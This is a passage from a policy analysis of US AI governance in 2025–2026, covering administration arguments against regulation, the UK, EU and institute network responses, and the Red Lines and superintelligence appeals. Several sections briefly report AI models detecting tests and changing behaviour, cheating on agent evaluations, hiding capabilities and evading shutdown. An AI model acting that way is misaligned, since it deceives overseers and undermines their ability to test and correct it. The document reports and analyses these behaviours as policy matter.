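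Vance could reply that a fixed threshold catches smaller companies every year as computing gets cheaper, and that once a regulator exists, the biggest firms will lobby it hardest. That is a good reason for governments to examine each proposed rule and ask who would gain from it, but they should also ask what its opponents would gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups gain from light regulation. However, his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*.

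The argument does not work against the United Nations. Its panel can only summarize research and cannot issue licenses or impose fines, so it is hard to see how any company could use it to shut out a rival.

### The cost of acting early

Vance compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said the new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred people from taking risks. He argues that nobody knows yet what AI will be good for, so rules written now will block useful applications along with harmful ones. On this view, the harms so far are modest, and courts and regulators can handle most of them under existing laws. Nobody notices the benefits that a rule prevents, such as a medicine that was never invented. Governments should therefore wait and correct problems as they appear.

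The best example for this argument is nuclear power, which Kratsios (2026) raised in New Delhi in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He called it a "foundation for a future of abundance" that went unrealized for decades. Countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal, and coal smoke also kills people, so excessive caution about a visible danger can cause a larger but less noticeable one.

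Defenders of the policy still want some rules for AI. Richards, of the US Chamber of Commerce, prefers rules that match the level of risk and rely mainly on existing law rather than one comprehensive statute. Kratsios also wanted regulation by sector and use, and he accepted that people would not trust AI without some policy to protect the public.

Waiting to regulate works well only when people can recover from their mistakes. Suppose a safety rule delays AI's benefits by one year but lowers by *p* the chance of a catastrophe that would end them permanently. If the benefits would otherwise continue at a steady rate for *N* years, the delay loses one year of benefits and the lower risk saves *p* × *N* years on average, so the rule is worth having when *p* × *N* is greater than 1. Someone who looks 50 years ahead should accept the delay if the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than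 two percentage points, and someone who looks 1,000 years ahead should accept it for more than a tenth of a point. This calculation understates the case for the rule because it leaves out everything else a catastrophe would destroy.

Nobody knows *p*, and a particular rule might not lower it. The R Street Institute argues that if Europe weakens American companies with layers of regulation, autocratic governments will fill the gap. Sacks made a similar point in January 2026, warning that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose the race (Fortune, 2026). If careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, AI will be delayed without becoming safer.

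This is a strong argument against one country restricting itself alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that also binds its competitors, which the administration says it does not want. The AI Action Plan also shows that officials accept precaution when they fear the danger. In it, they proposed compulsory screening of DNA orders before anyone had used AI to cause a pandemic.

Many industries also thrive under safety regulation, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in August after Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a DMV (the state office that issues driving licenses) for AI. The comparison mocks bureaucracy, but Americans drive a great deal even though they need licenses.

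### Central control and tyranny

In New Delhi, Kratsios repeated his Security Council warning that measures taken in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". Trump has called global governance a form of "coercion and dominance", according to *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, an article in the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter, Nonzero.

The argument is stronger than these phrases suggest. AI can give whoever controls it great power over other people, through surveillance, censorship and propaganda. A rule that binds every developer in the world needs an authority that can inspect all of them and stop any of them. That authority would itself have power over AI, and nobody could escape it by moving to another country. Governments trying to prevent a disaster that might never happen would create the means for tyranny, which has happened many times.

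Sacks put the same fear in commercial terms. According to Lichtenberg, Sacks wrote in August 2025 that five American companies were competing on frontier models, and that cheap open models, which anyone can download and adapt, spread power further. Sacks thought this competition prevented an "Orwellian" outcome in which one model or faction ruled everyone.

But power can concentrate without any regulator, as Bengio warned the Security Council. Competition among five companies in one country may still look like a monopoly to people in Nairobi. Sacks himself found the possibility alarming a year later. In August 2026, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker, repeating what others had told him, claimed that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called the vision "hubristic", according to Fortune.

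International rules also don't always require a world authority. Secretary-General Guterres reminded the Council that governments had agreed on rules for nuclear arms control and aviation safety. International inspectors visit civil nuclear plants in many countries, and those countries still govern themselves.

A defender of Kratsios could answer that AI is harder to contain than uranium or airliners. Software is easy to copy and computers are everywhere, so enforcing a global ban on dangerous training might require much closer monitoring of private life and business than nuclear inspections do. Today's largest models need huge, conspicuous data centers, which makes monitoring easier, but that may not last. The fear of tyranny is therefore a serious objection to a world agency that licenses AI, but a weak objection to a yearly report.

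### China's influence in international bodies

The AI Action Plan's complaint about Chinese influence has a reasonable case behind it. Most UN bodies give every state a voice, however it treats its own citizens, and China works hard to win support from poorer countries. Mok writes that China has spent decades trying to replace an internet governance system that includes companies and civil society groups with one led by governments. He thinks it now sees a chance to do this for AI through the UN's ITU, whose committees have already published more than 150 AI-related standards. On this argument, if international bodies write the rules for AI, some of those rules will suit governments that censor and spy on their people, so Washington should keep such bodies weak.

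The best objection is that a government has even less influence when it is absent. The United States stayed away when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, and CSIS warned of a "leadership vacuum" that China seemed ready to fill. American participation has also worked before, as when the American candidate to lead the ITU defeated a former Russian minister in 2022. CSIS noted that the AI Action Plan advised using international bodies, but Kratsios seemed set on shrinking their role.

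But influence over a weak body is not worth much. CSIS also says that the American rejection makes the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because the world can do little to govern AI without the country that leads in it. Washington can shape the rules another way, by selling other countries American chips, models and software so that the way those products work becomes the standard. If most governments run American systems, a Chinese victory in a UN drafting session may change very little.

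This reply is fairly persuasive for technical standards, at least while American products stay ahead. It does not address dangers that cross borders, because exporting American software to Kenya does not make a laboratory in China more careful. That would require negotiating with the Chinese government, in the UN or elsewhere.

### Who has the right to decide

In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a summary of an article by Paul Steidler, praised him for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy.

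The argument is that people should live under rules made by officials they can vote out. Voters cannot remove international officials, who answer to governments, including many that never face a free election. Countries also want different things from AI. Each nation should therefore make its own rules, so that its citizens can change their minds.

The sovereignty argument is more interesting than the suspicion of incumbents because it would hold even if every warning about AI were true. But it proves less than Kratsios wanted, because American voters can remove their own president but not China's leaders. Wright pointed out that sovereignty offers no protection against a pandemic that someone abroad starts with an AI-designed weapon, or against malicious software that copies itself and adapts. He also feared that a race to superintelligence could end in war, because the losing country would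 have a strong motive to cripple the other's AI program, by bombing it if necessary.

People outside the United States have the same complaint about Washington. Kratsios boasted that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were in other countries. None of them can vote on what an American company releases. If the principle is that people should have a say in what affects them, it supports some form of international agreement.

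Kratsios warned countries against joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Treaties fit neither description. A sovereign state chooses whether to sign one, its parliament can often debate it, and most treaties allow it to leave. Kratsios also placed some of his hopes in cooperation among statesmen, which usually produces treaties. On a fair reading, his principle rules out a body that imposes rules on countries without their consent but allows negotiated agreements, even strict ones.

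Many smaller countries want the UN involved to protect their sovereignty. CSIS found that governments speaking at the Dialogue and during the vote on the August resolution often stressed their own right to shape AI governance. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that his first concern was states' sovereignty over their data. Bengio raised a different threat and asked governments not to cede "collective human and national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy".

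Washington offers these countries "sovereign AI", by which Kratsios means American technology that they own and run themselves. He admitted that no country can realistically build everything on its own. But buying from one supplier is risky. In June 2026, the administration cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models for almost three weeks.

### Existential risk and the demand for demonstration

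Kratsios's phrase "so-called existential risk" had a longer history in the administration. Sacks had published the most serious version of the argument six weeks earlier, under the claim that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". ("Doomer" is a rude word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.)

Sacks said that doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the best models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He wrote that they still needed people to give them context, write their prompts and check their output, and that at setting their own objectives, "AI models are still at zero". He called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself" and described the situation as "Goldilocks", neither too hot nor too cold.

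People can test this claim against evidence, unlike the charge of being "ideological". Sacks was right that a failed prediction should count against the people who made it, but the failure he described affects only the scenario of a single runaway model. Bengio's argument requires systems that are more capable than people and that nobody knows how to control reliably, and five companies could build those as easily as one. Bengio was also talking about the next five to ten years, while Sacks was describing August 2025.

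Trump has since adopted a new official term for AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page, it better captures the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities". The change is mostly advertising, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that powerful AI is hype.

Sacks later criticized the doomers' funding as well as their predictions. In November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology. She traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors connected with Effective Altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good they can. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.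 Sacks called the funding "propaganda money" and cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The funding matters because a small group of donors can make an idea look more popular among experts than it is. But the poll compares two countries that differ in many ways besides American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about Effective Altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which these billionaires don't talk about. He added that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". Sacks's accusations are also hard to reconcile, since a company that spreads fear to win a market is cynical, while a donor who gives away a fortune to prevent extinction presumably believes in the danger.

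The phrase "demonstrable risks", from Lutnick's 2025 statement on CAISI, implies a better argument than the others. Testers can measure how well a model attacks computers, but they cannot show that AI will cause human extinction. If officials act on dangers that nobody can demonstrate, they cannot tell sound warnings from frightening stories, and anyone who can imagine a danger can use it to demand any restriction. Policy should therefore be based on risks that testers can demonstrate.

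However, the only way to demonstrate a complete and permanent loss of control is to let it happen, and afterward nobody could apply the lesson. Requiring a demonstration first amounts to deciding never to act, however good the other evidence becomes. Governments already plan for other unlikely disasters without waiting for one to happen. Some maintain nuclear deterrents even though no country has fought a full-scale nuclear war, and engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

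Defenders of the demonstrable-risk standard can reasonably reply that engineers have records of broken pumps, while forecasts about superintelligence rest largely on argument. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost anything, so such reasoning needs some limits.

Officials can adapt the engineers' method by asking for evidence about each step toward disaster, such as whether models mislead their testers, copy themselves or resist correction, and by deciding beforehand which results would trigger which responses. The "red lines" that Bengio supports are an attempt to do this. The American center has moved a little in the same direction. In late 2026 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still listed "demonstrable risks" as the center's focus, with the same three examples as before, but it also featured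 a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. Such cheating is evidence that testers can collect now about whether models do what people intend, though it does not mean that a model is about to exterminate anyone.

### The danger and the remedy

In his Security Council speech, Kratsios rejected centralized control by international bodies and, a few sentences later, dismissed existential risk. CSIS may well be right that officials connect the two, but his judgment about institutions does not follow from his judgment about AI, or vice versa.

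Many people accept the danger and still avoid international rules. David Krueger, an AI researcher who signed the call for red lines, told Wright that five or ten years ago everyone he talked to in the AI safety community agreed that international cooperation was needed. Then, he said, people went to Washington and "started playing insider politics". He thinks some sincerely believe that the United States has to beat China, while others are opportunists or afraid to disagree with their colleagues. Krueger calls the race "completely crazy", but the sincere view is coherent. Someone could believe that AI might escape human control, that China would cheat on any treaty, and that the safest outcome is for the more careful country to stay far ahead. This reasoning depends on the leading country being careful and its rival not panicking.

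Other people want global institutions without worrying much about extinction. Algeria's foreign minister asked the Security Council for rules on military AI and help with a lack of infrastructure, saying that Africa has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its capacity to store and process data. A government with these concerns would want a UN role even if it were certain that AI could never escape human control. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found an international partnership on AI in 2020. Both happened years before company heads signed a statement about extinction.

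Most of the administration's better arguments, about tyranny, accountability and China, concern institutions. Even if they are all correct, a model could still escape its developers' control, and the United States would then need some other remedy. Trump has proposed one for biological weapons. The AI Action Plan comes closest to one for loss of control with its research program, which might make American models safer, but developers in other countries could ignore the results.

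## Did other governments follow Washington?

Other governments followed Washington only partly. After Vance's speech in February 2025, Britain's AI safety institute and the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The European Union withdrew one proposed AI law and postponed parts of another. But none of them dismissed existential risk as Kratsios had, and most kept doing the technical work. Direct evidence of American pressure exists only in the EU's case.

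The timing of these decisions alone does not show how much the United States influenced them. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, a cheap, openly available model that came close to the best American ones. Several European governments had also begun to worry more about growth than about AI's risks. All three could explain a change made after January 2025, so governments' stated reasons and earlier policies are also useful evidence.

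| Change | Decided | Official reason | Evidence of American pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive | February 2025 | No agreement among member states; competitiveness | Timing only; the EU denied it |
| Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | A clearer focus on security | Timing only |
| EU postpones its rules on high-risk AI | Proposed November 2025, in force July 2026 | Late technical standards; less red tape | An unnamed EU official described discussions with Washington |
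| International network of safety institutes changes its name | December 2025 | Long-term priorities and the pace of AI | None published |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The announcement came three days after Vance's speech and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, and this timing is the main reason to suspect American influence. But Lutnick did not rename the American institute until June, so if either government copied the other's name change, Washington copied London.

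Kyle said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to work on criminal misuse of AI, but said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

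Kyle's statement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech does fit the American explanation, since Vance had just attacked "ideological bias" and censorship in Paris. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the national security website Lawfare, that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* also calls the new remit a significant departure from the original one.

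However, Kyle's officials had probably spent more than three days preparing a new name and a joint team with another ministry. Britain was already focused on growth. According to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, a government plan published in January relied heavily on AI but never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat".

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that other parts of his department would deal with bias. He did not mention the United States. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the full extent of these risks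 was still unknown, but that "we cannot afford to ignore them".

Britain's change was therefore quite different from the American one. Kyle dropped subjects that the Trump administration mocked but kept loss of control as a subject, which Lutnick's department left out of CAISI's tasks. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", whereas Lutnick's department told CAISI to look for hidden malicious behavior only in adversaries' AI.

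The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worried instead that the government was turning toward military uses of frontier AI, which carry their own security risks. It saw the government institute's partnership with a defense laboratory as evidence of this.

British ministers continued to talk about extreme possibilities. Lammy talked about superintelligence in his speech to the Security Council, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

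### The network of institutes

American officials launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members hoped to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The United States remained one of the ten members, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

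British officials said the name change reflected the network's "evolving priorities". Their announcement used "safety" only in the network's old name and never used the word "risk". They presented testing mainly as a way to increase public trust, which would help people adopt AI and businesses grow. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), was blunter than the official text.

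No government has said publicly that the Americans asked for the network's new name. American influence is easier to infer here than in Britain's case, though, because the United States belonged to the network and had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. A network for "safety institutes" would have been awkward for officials from a center that no longer used the term. The other members needed the Americans, since most leading developers are American and CAISI had agreements to test some of their models. Changing the name was an easy way to keep them involved.

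The members continued to cooperate. They later met in Seoul, where they worked on international best practice for evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Kraus also lists an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes and joint tests by several other institutes.

Losing the word "safety" still matters, because a stated purpose helps officials decide what to work on when money is short. If the network exists to improve safety, its members should test whether models can help make weapons or evade their operators, whereas a measurement network could spend its time on translation or customer service tests without breaking any promise.

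### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio chairs, first came out in January 2025 with the US Department of Commerce named on it. The United States did not back the second edition, published on 3 February 2026.

Bengio said the Americans had commented on earlier versions but declined to endorse the final one. The Commerce Department did not explain why. Officials may have disliked the findings or been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. The refusal is consistent with Kratsios's speech at the Security Council, but there is no public evidence that his view of existential risk caused it.

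Other governments did not follow Washington in its refusal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Britain and China supported the report, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, contributed a statement to the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

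Backing the report was fairly easy for a government. The experts had full control over its content, so a government could nominate a panel member without agreeing with every finding, and the report places no duties on anyone. This makes the American refusal more striking. According to the report, some models could tell when people were testing them and change their behavior, and several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Both findings concern the national security risks that CAISI was directed to evaluate under the AI Action Plan.

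### The European Union

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its plan for the year, which listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. It had proposed the law in 2022 to make it easier for people to win compensation for harm caused by AI, but now said there was "no foreseeable agreement" on it among member states.

The Commission can hardly have written its yearly plan in response to a speech given the same day, though its officials already knew roughly what the new American government thought. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal already had poor prospects. According to Kraus, France had been questioning the proposal since well before Trump's election.

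The EU denied yielding to Trump when it dialed back its AI rules, and its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Financial Times that the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy (Gülen, 2025, *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*). A week later, another Commission official told a European Parliament committee that the proposed AI liability directive had simply been difficult. Its supporters there blamed pressure from the technology industry, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. These accounts differ, but European governments and companies could have blocked the directive without help from Washington.

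The evidence of American pressure is much stronger for the EU's code of practice. The code explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can meet the AI Act's requirements on transparency, copyright and risk management. In March 2025, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared that the Commission might weaken the code under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025).

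In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code, which the Americans reportedly called "excessively burdensome". A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025).

The Commission then missed its 2 May legal deadline for finishing the code, a delay that Haeck (2025), writing for Politico, linked to heavy American lobbying. The letter probably achieved nothing beyond this delay. The Commission had said it would not give up on the code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The duties that the code explains took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

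The EU did delay another part of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which became law on 27 July 2026. The Act has strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who can borrow money. Companies were supposed to comply with these rules from August 2026 but now have until 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

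In the law's preamble, EU legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies cannot easily prove that they meet standards that are still unfinished. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described broader aims, including reducing red tape, heading off criticism from Big Tech and making Europe more competitive. The Commission insisted that "Simplification is not deregulation."

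Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects this language to a report on Europe's economy by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. Draghi delivered it in September 2024, two months before Trump's election. Raposo thinks the AI Act regulates too much and that the Omnibus mostly gave Brussels more time.

While the Commission was preparing the package, a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the AI Act, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Trump had recently threatened heavy tariffs on countries whose technology rules he considered discriminatory. "Engaging" could mean anything from listening to negotiating the text, so it is unclear how much Washington influenced the package.

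The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed rules about ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, but not rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It also gave the EU's AI Office, which supervises those models, stronger powers to investigate, inspect and impose penalties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the Trump administration wanted Brussels to stop regulating American developers, it largely failed.

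### Growth, DeepSeek or Washington?

The evidence of an early start is strongest for the turn to growth. In mid-2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the developers of these models should regulate themselves. Kraus connects France's reversal to ChatGPT's success and to Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could "kill Mistral". These developments did not depend on Trump, and they explain much of what France did with the Paris summit.

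The influence of DeepSeek's R1 is harder to assess. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article on the Paris summit, attributes the growing divisions over AI governance partly to competition between countries and to strong open models like R1. A government could easily have concluded from R1 that a small company could catch up with American developers if regulators left it alone. But it could also have concluded that dangerous abilities would soon spread to anyone with a computer, which is an argument for more safety work. Kyle's instruction to test open models from anywhere may have been partly a response to DeepSeek. None of the governments gave R1 as its reason for the changes described here, so R1 probably strengthened an existing enthusiasm for growth rather than causing it.

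American influence is clearest in texts that needed American approval. In June 2025 the G7 leaders, including Trump, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus contrasts it with the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which recommended testing for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Because the leaders adopt such statements together, the 2025 text could include little about danger that Trump would not accept.

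Kraus also suggests that leaders worried about tariffs or military aid may have avoided pushing policies that would annoy Trump. This is plausible but almost impossible to document, because a government that decides not to propose a policy usually leaves no record.

The loss of American leadership probably mattered as much as American pressure. According to Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, the 2023 code was "built heavily upon" promises companies had made to the Biden White House. Blinken's diplomats had also drafted the UN's first AI resolution and launched the network of institutes. Even without pressure from Washington, this work would lose momentum unless another government took it over.

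A Straits Times commentary on the Paris summit argued that discussion of AI risk moved to backrooms and side events "chiefly on account of US pressure", though the French set the overall tone. This overstates Washington's influence, because the hosts had planned an investment summit and the EU had approved the declaration before Vance arrived. The claim about US pressure fits the G7 statement better.

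### What governments kept

By 2026 many governments agreed with Washington about growth and with the UN about risk. In June, 34 other nations signed an American statement on AI that favored growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). That month the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI.

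Less than two weeks later, governments met in Geneva for the first full Global Dialogue. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and asked for independent science. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. America's European and Asian allies had already voted for the UN scientific panel in February.

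Some support for the UN came from motives other than fear of AI. Before the Geneva meeting, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what it should cover. Governments were the only group to rank help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China was also recruiting countries. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues consider part of an alternative system for governing AI.

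Some governments kept discussing extreme risks without the United States. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported that policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India spoke at an event on AI "red lines" during the UN meetings in September 2025, and that no American official did. A year later, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. She wrote that even Xi Jinping sounded more cautious.

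## How were humanity-wide warnings received in the US?

The White House paid little attention to the two largest appeals of 2025 that warned of AI risks to all of humanity, and its officials dismissed the ideas behind them. Other Americans were more receptive. A few of Trump's best-known allies signed one of the appeals, senators from both parties wrote about loss of control and superintelligence, and by autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. But American politicians who took up the warnings usually spoke of protecting Americans, and few wanted other governments involved.

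### What the appeals asked for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 and backed by scientists, former leaders and campaigners, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. The Statement on Superintelligence, published that October, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

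Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the Red Lines campaign. On its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they define a red line as a ban on a use or behavior of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Examples include letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and building one that can copy itself without human permission. They endorse no specific list because they want scientists and diplomats to write it. They suggest enforcing the limits through a treaty, national regulators that license advanced AI, and an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites.

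More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, up from about 200 at first. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; and several Chinese professors. The Chinese AI company Z.ai has also signed. The only American politician among the signers featured on the website is Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator in California.

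The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, also organized the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement makes a one-sentence demand, and its short introduction lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction". The statement's website later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

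The statement does not specify who would impose the ban. If only the United States did, a less careful country could carry on, which is the objection American officials raise to any slowdown. The Red Lines call avoids this problem because its limits would bind every country that joined, but it would need the kind of international control Kratsios opposed.

### The official response

The nearest thing to an official answer to the Red Lines call was Kratsios's Security Council speech, given the same week that campaigners launched the call. He dismissed both the proposed remedy and the worst of the dangers.

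No American official spoke at AI Safety Connect, the red lines event during the UN meetings. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded it and signed the call, told Axios that he wanted the US government to be "more publicly supportive". His chief of staff, Uma Kalkar, said that Americans had attended their events, though not always as government representatives, and that nobody was ignoring the subject. As organizers hoping for American support, both had a reason to describe its absence mildly.

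The campaign's organizers say they held six workshops in five countries over the next six months. They list officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark among the attendees. Researchers from American AI companies took part, but the organizers name no one from the US government.

Proponents of these warnings have also tried to find support in American policy. They cite the AI Action Plan's call for better testing, which could help governments decide where to draw the lines. They also claim that Vance has voiced support for binding international guardrails, but they cite no speech or document. In Paris, Vance accepted international rules only if they encouraged AI, so the claim needs better evidence.

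The statement on superintelligence drew even less of a response. In the Reuters report *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Dastin (2025) wrote that many people in the technology industry and the US government had opposed such pauses because they thought the worries were unwarranted and bad for innovation and growth. The article contains no response from the White House. A few weeks later, Sacks attacked the donors behind such warnings, but he was criticizing the whole movement rather than this statement in particular.

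Governments often leave open letters unanswered. Biden did not pause AI development after the 2023 letter either, though he introduced some safety measures within months. In the two months after the superintelligence statement, Trump's main new step on AI regulation was an order against state AI laws. By staying silent, officials avoided saying what evidence would persuade them that superintelligence was dangerous, and gave the signers no argument to answer.

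### Signers close to the president

The variety of signers made it hard for the administration to treat the superintelligence statement as a project of its opponents. They included Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the retired admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan; and two conservative broadcasters with large audiences, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also named Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The newsletter disclosed that the statement's organizer gives money to its publisher. The Future of Life Institute counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, among the signers.

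Bannon was Trump's chief strategist in his first term and remains one of his best-known supporters. Dastin saw Bannon's signature as a sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right, while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential jobs in the administration. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization allied with Trump, also reported on the statement, which demanded a ban and by then had more than 29,000 signatures.

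In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies wrote to the president, asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before companies released them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another signer was Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had been fairly pleased with the AI Action Plan ten months earlier.

This letter made a much smaller request than the superintelligence statement and was about a different group of people. The signers complained about "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They appealed to American greatness and to the public's right to protection from powerful companies. Vance also distrusted large AI companies, which made him suspicious of safety rules, whereas Bannon's group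 wanted the government to control what the companies released.

Axios reported that most of the White House held the opposite view, and that even officials who liked testing had backed away from government approval. Two weeks later, Trump's order asked developers to provide early access voluntarily. The allies got some of the testing they wanted, but not the approval power. Their letter did make it harder to describe concern about powerful AI as an invention of wealthy liberal donors.

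### A Republican and a Democrat on loss of control

On 29 September 2025, five days after Kratsios called existential risk an ideological fixation, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to measure that risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same as the general threshold in Biden's revoked order.

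Developers would have to take part. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and nobody could deploy a model without complying. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. These requirements would be much stricter than CAISI's voluntary testing.

The bill defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving the people who design or operate an AI system, for example by hiding the system's capabilities or trying to get around a shutdown. It gives seven alternative definitions of a "loss-of-control scenario". One is a system that subverts oversight or shutdown. Another is any system that departs from its operators' rules, which would include a shopping chatbot that offers a forbidden discount. Testers who applied the definition literally would record thousands of trivial failures alongside the dangerous ones.

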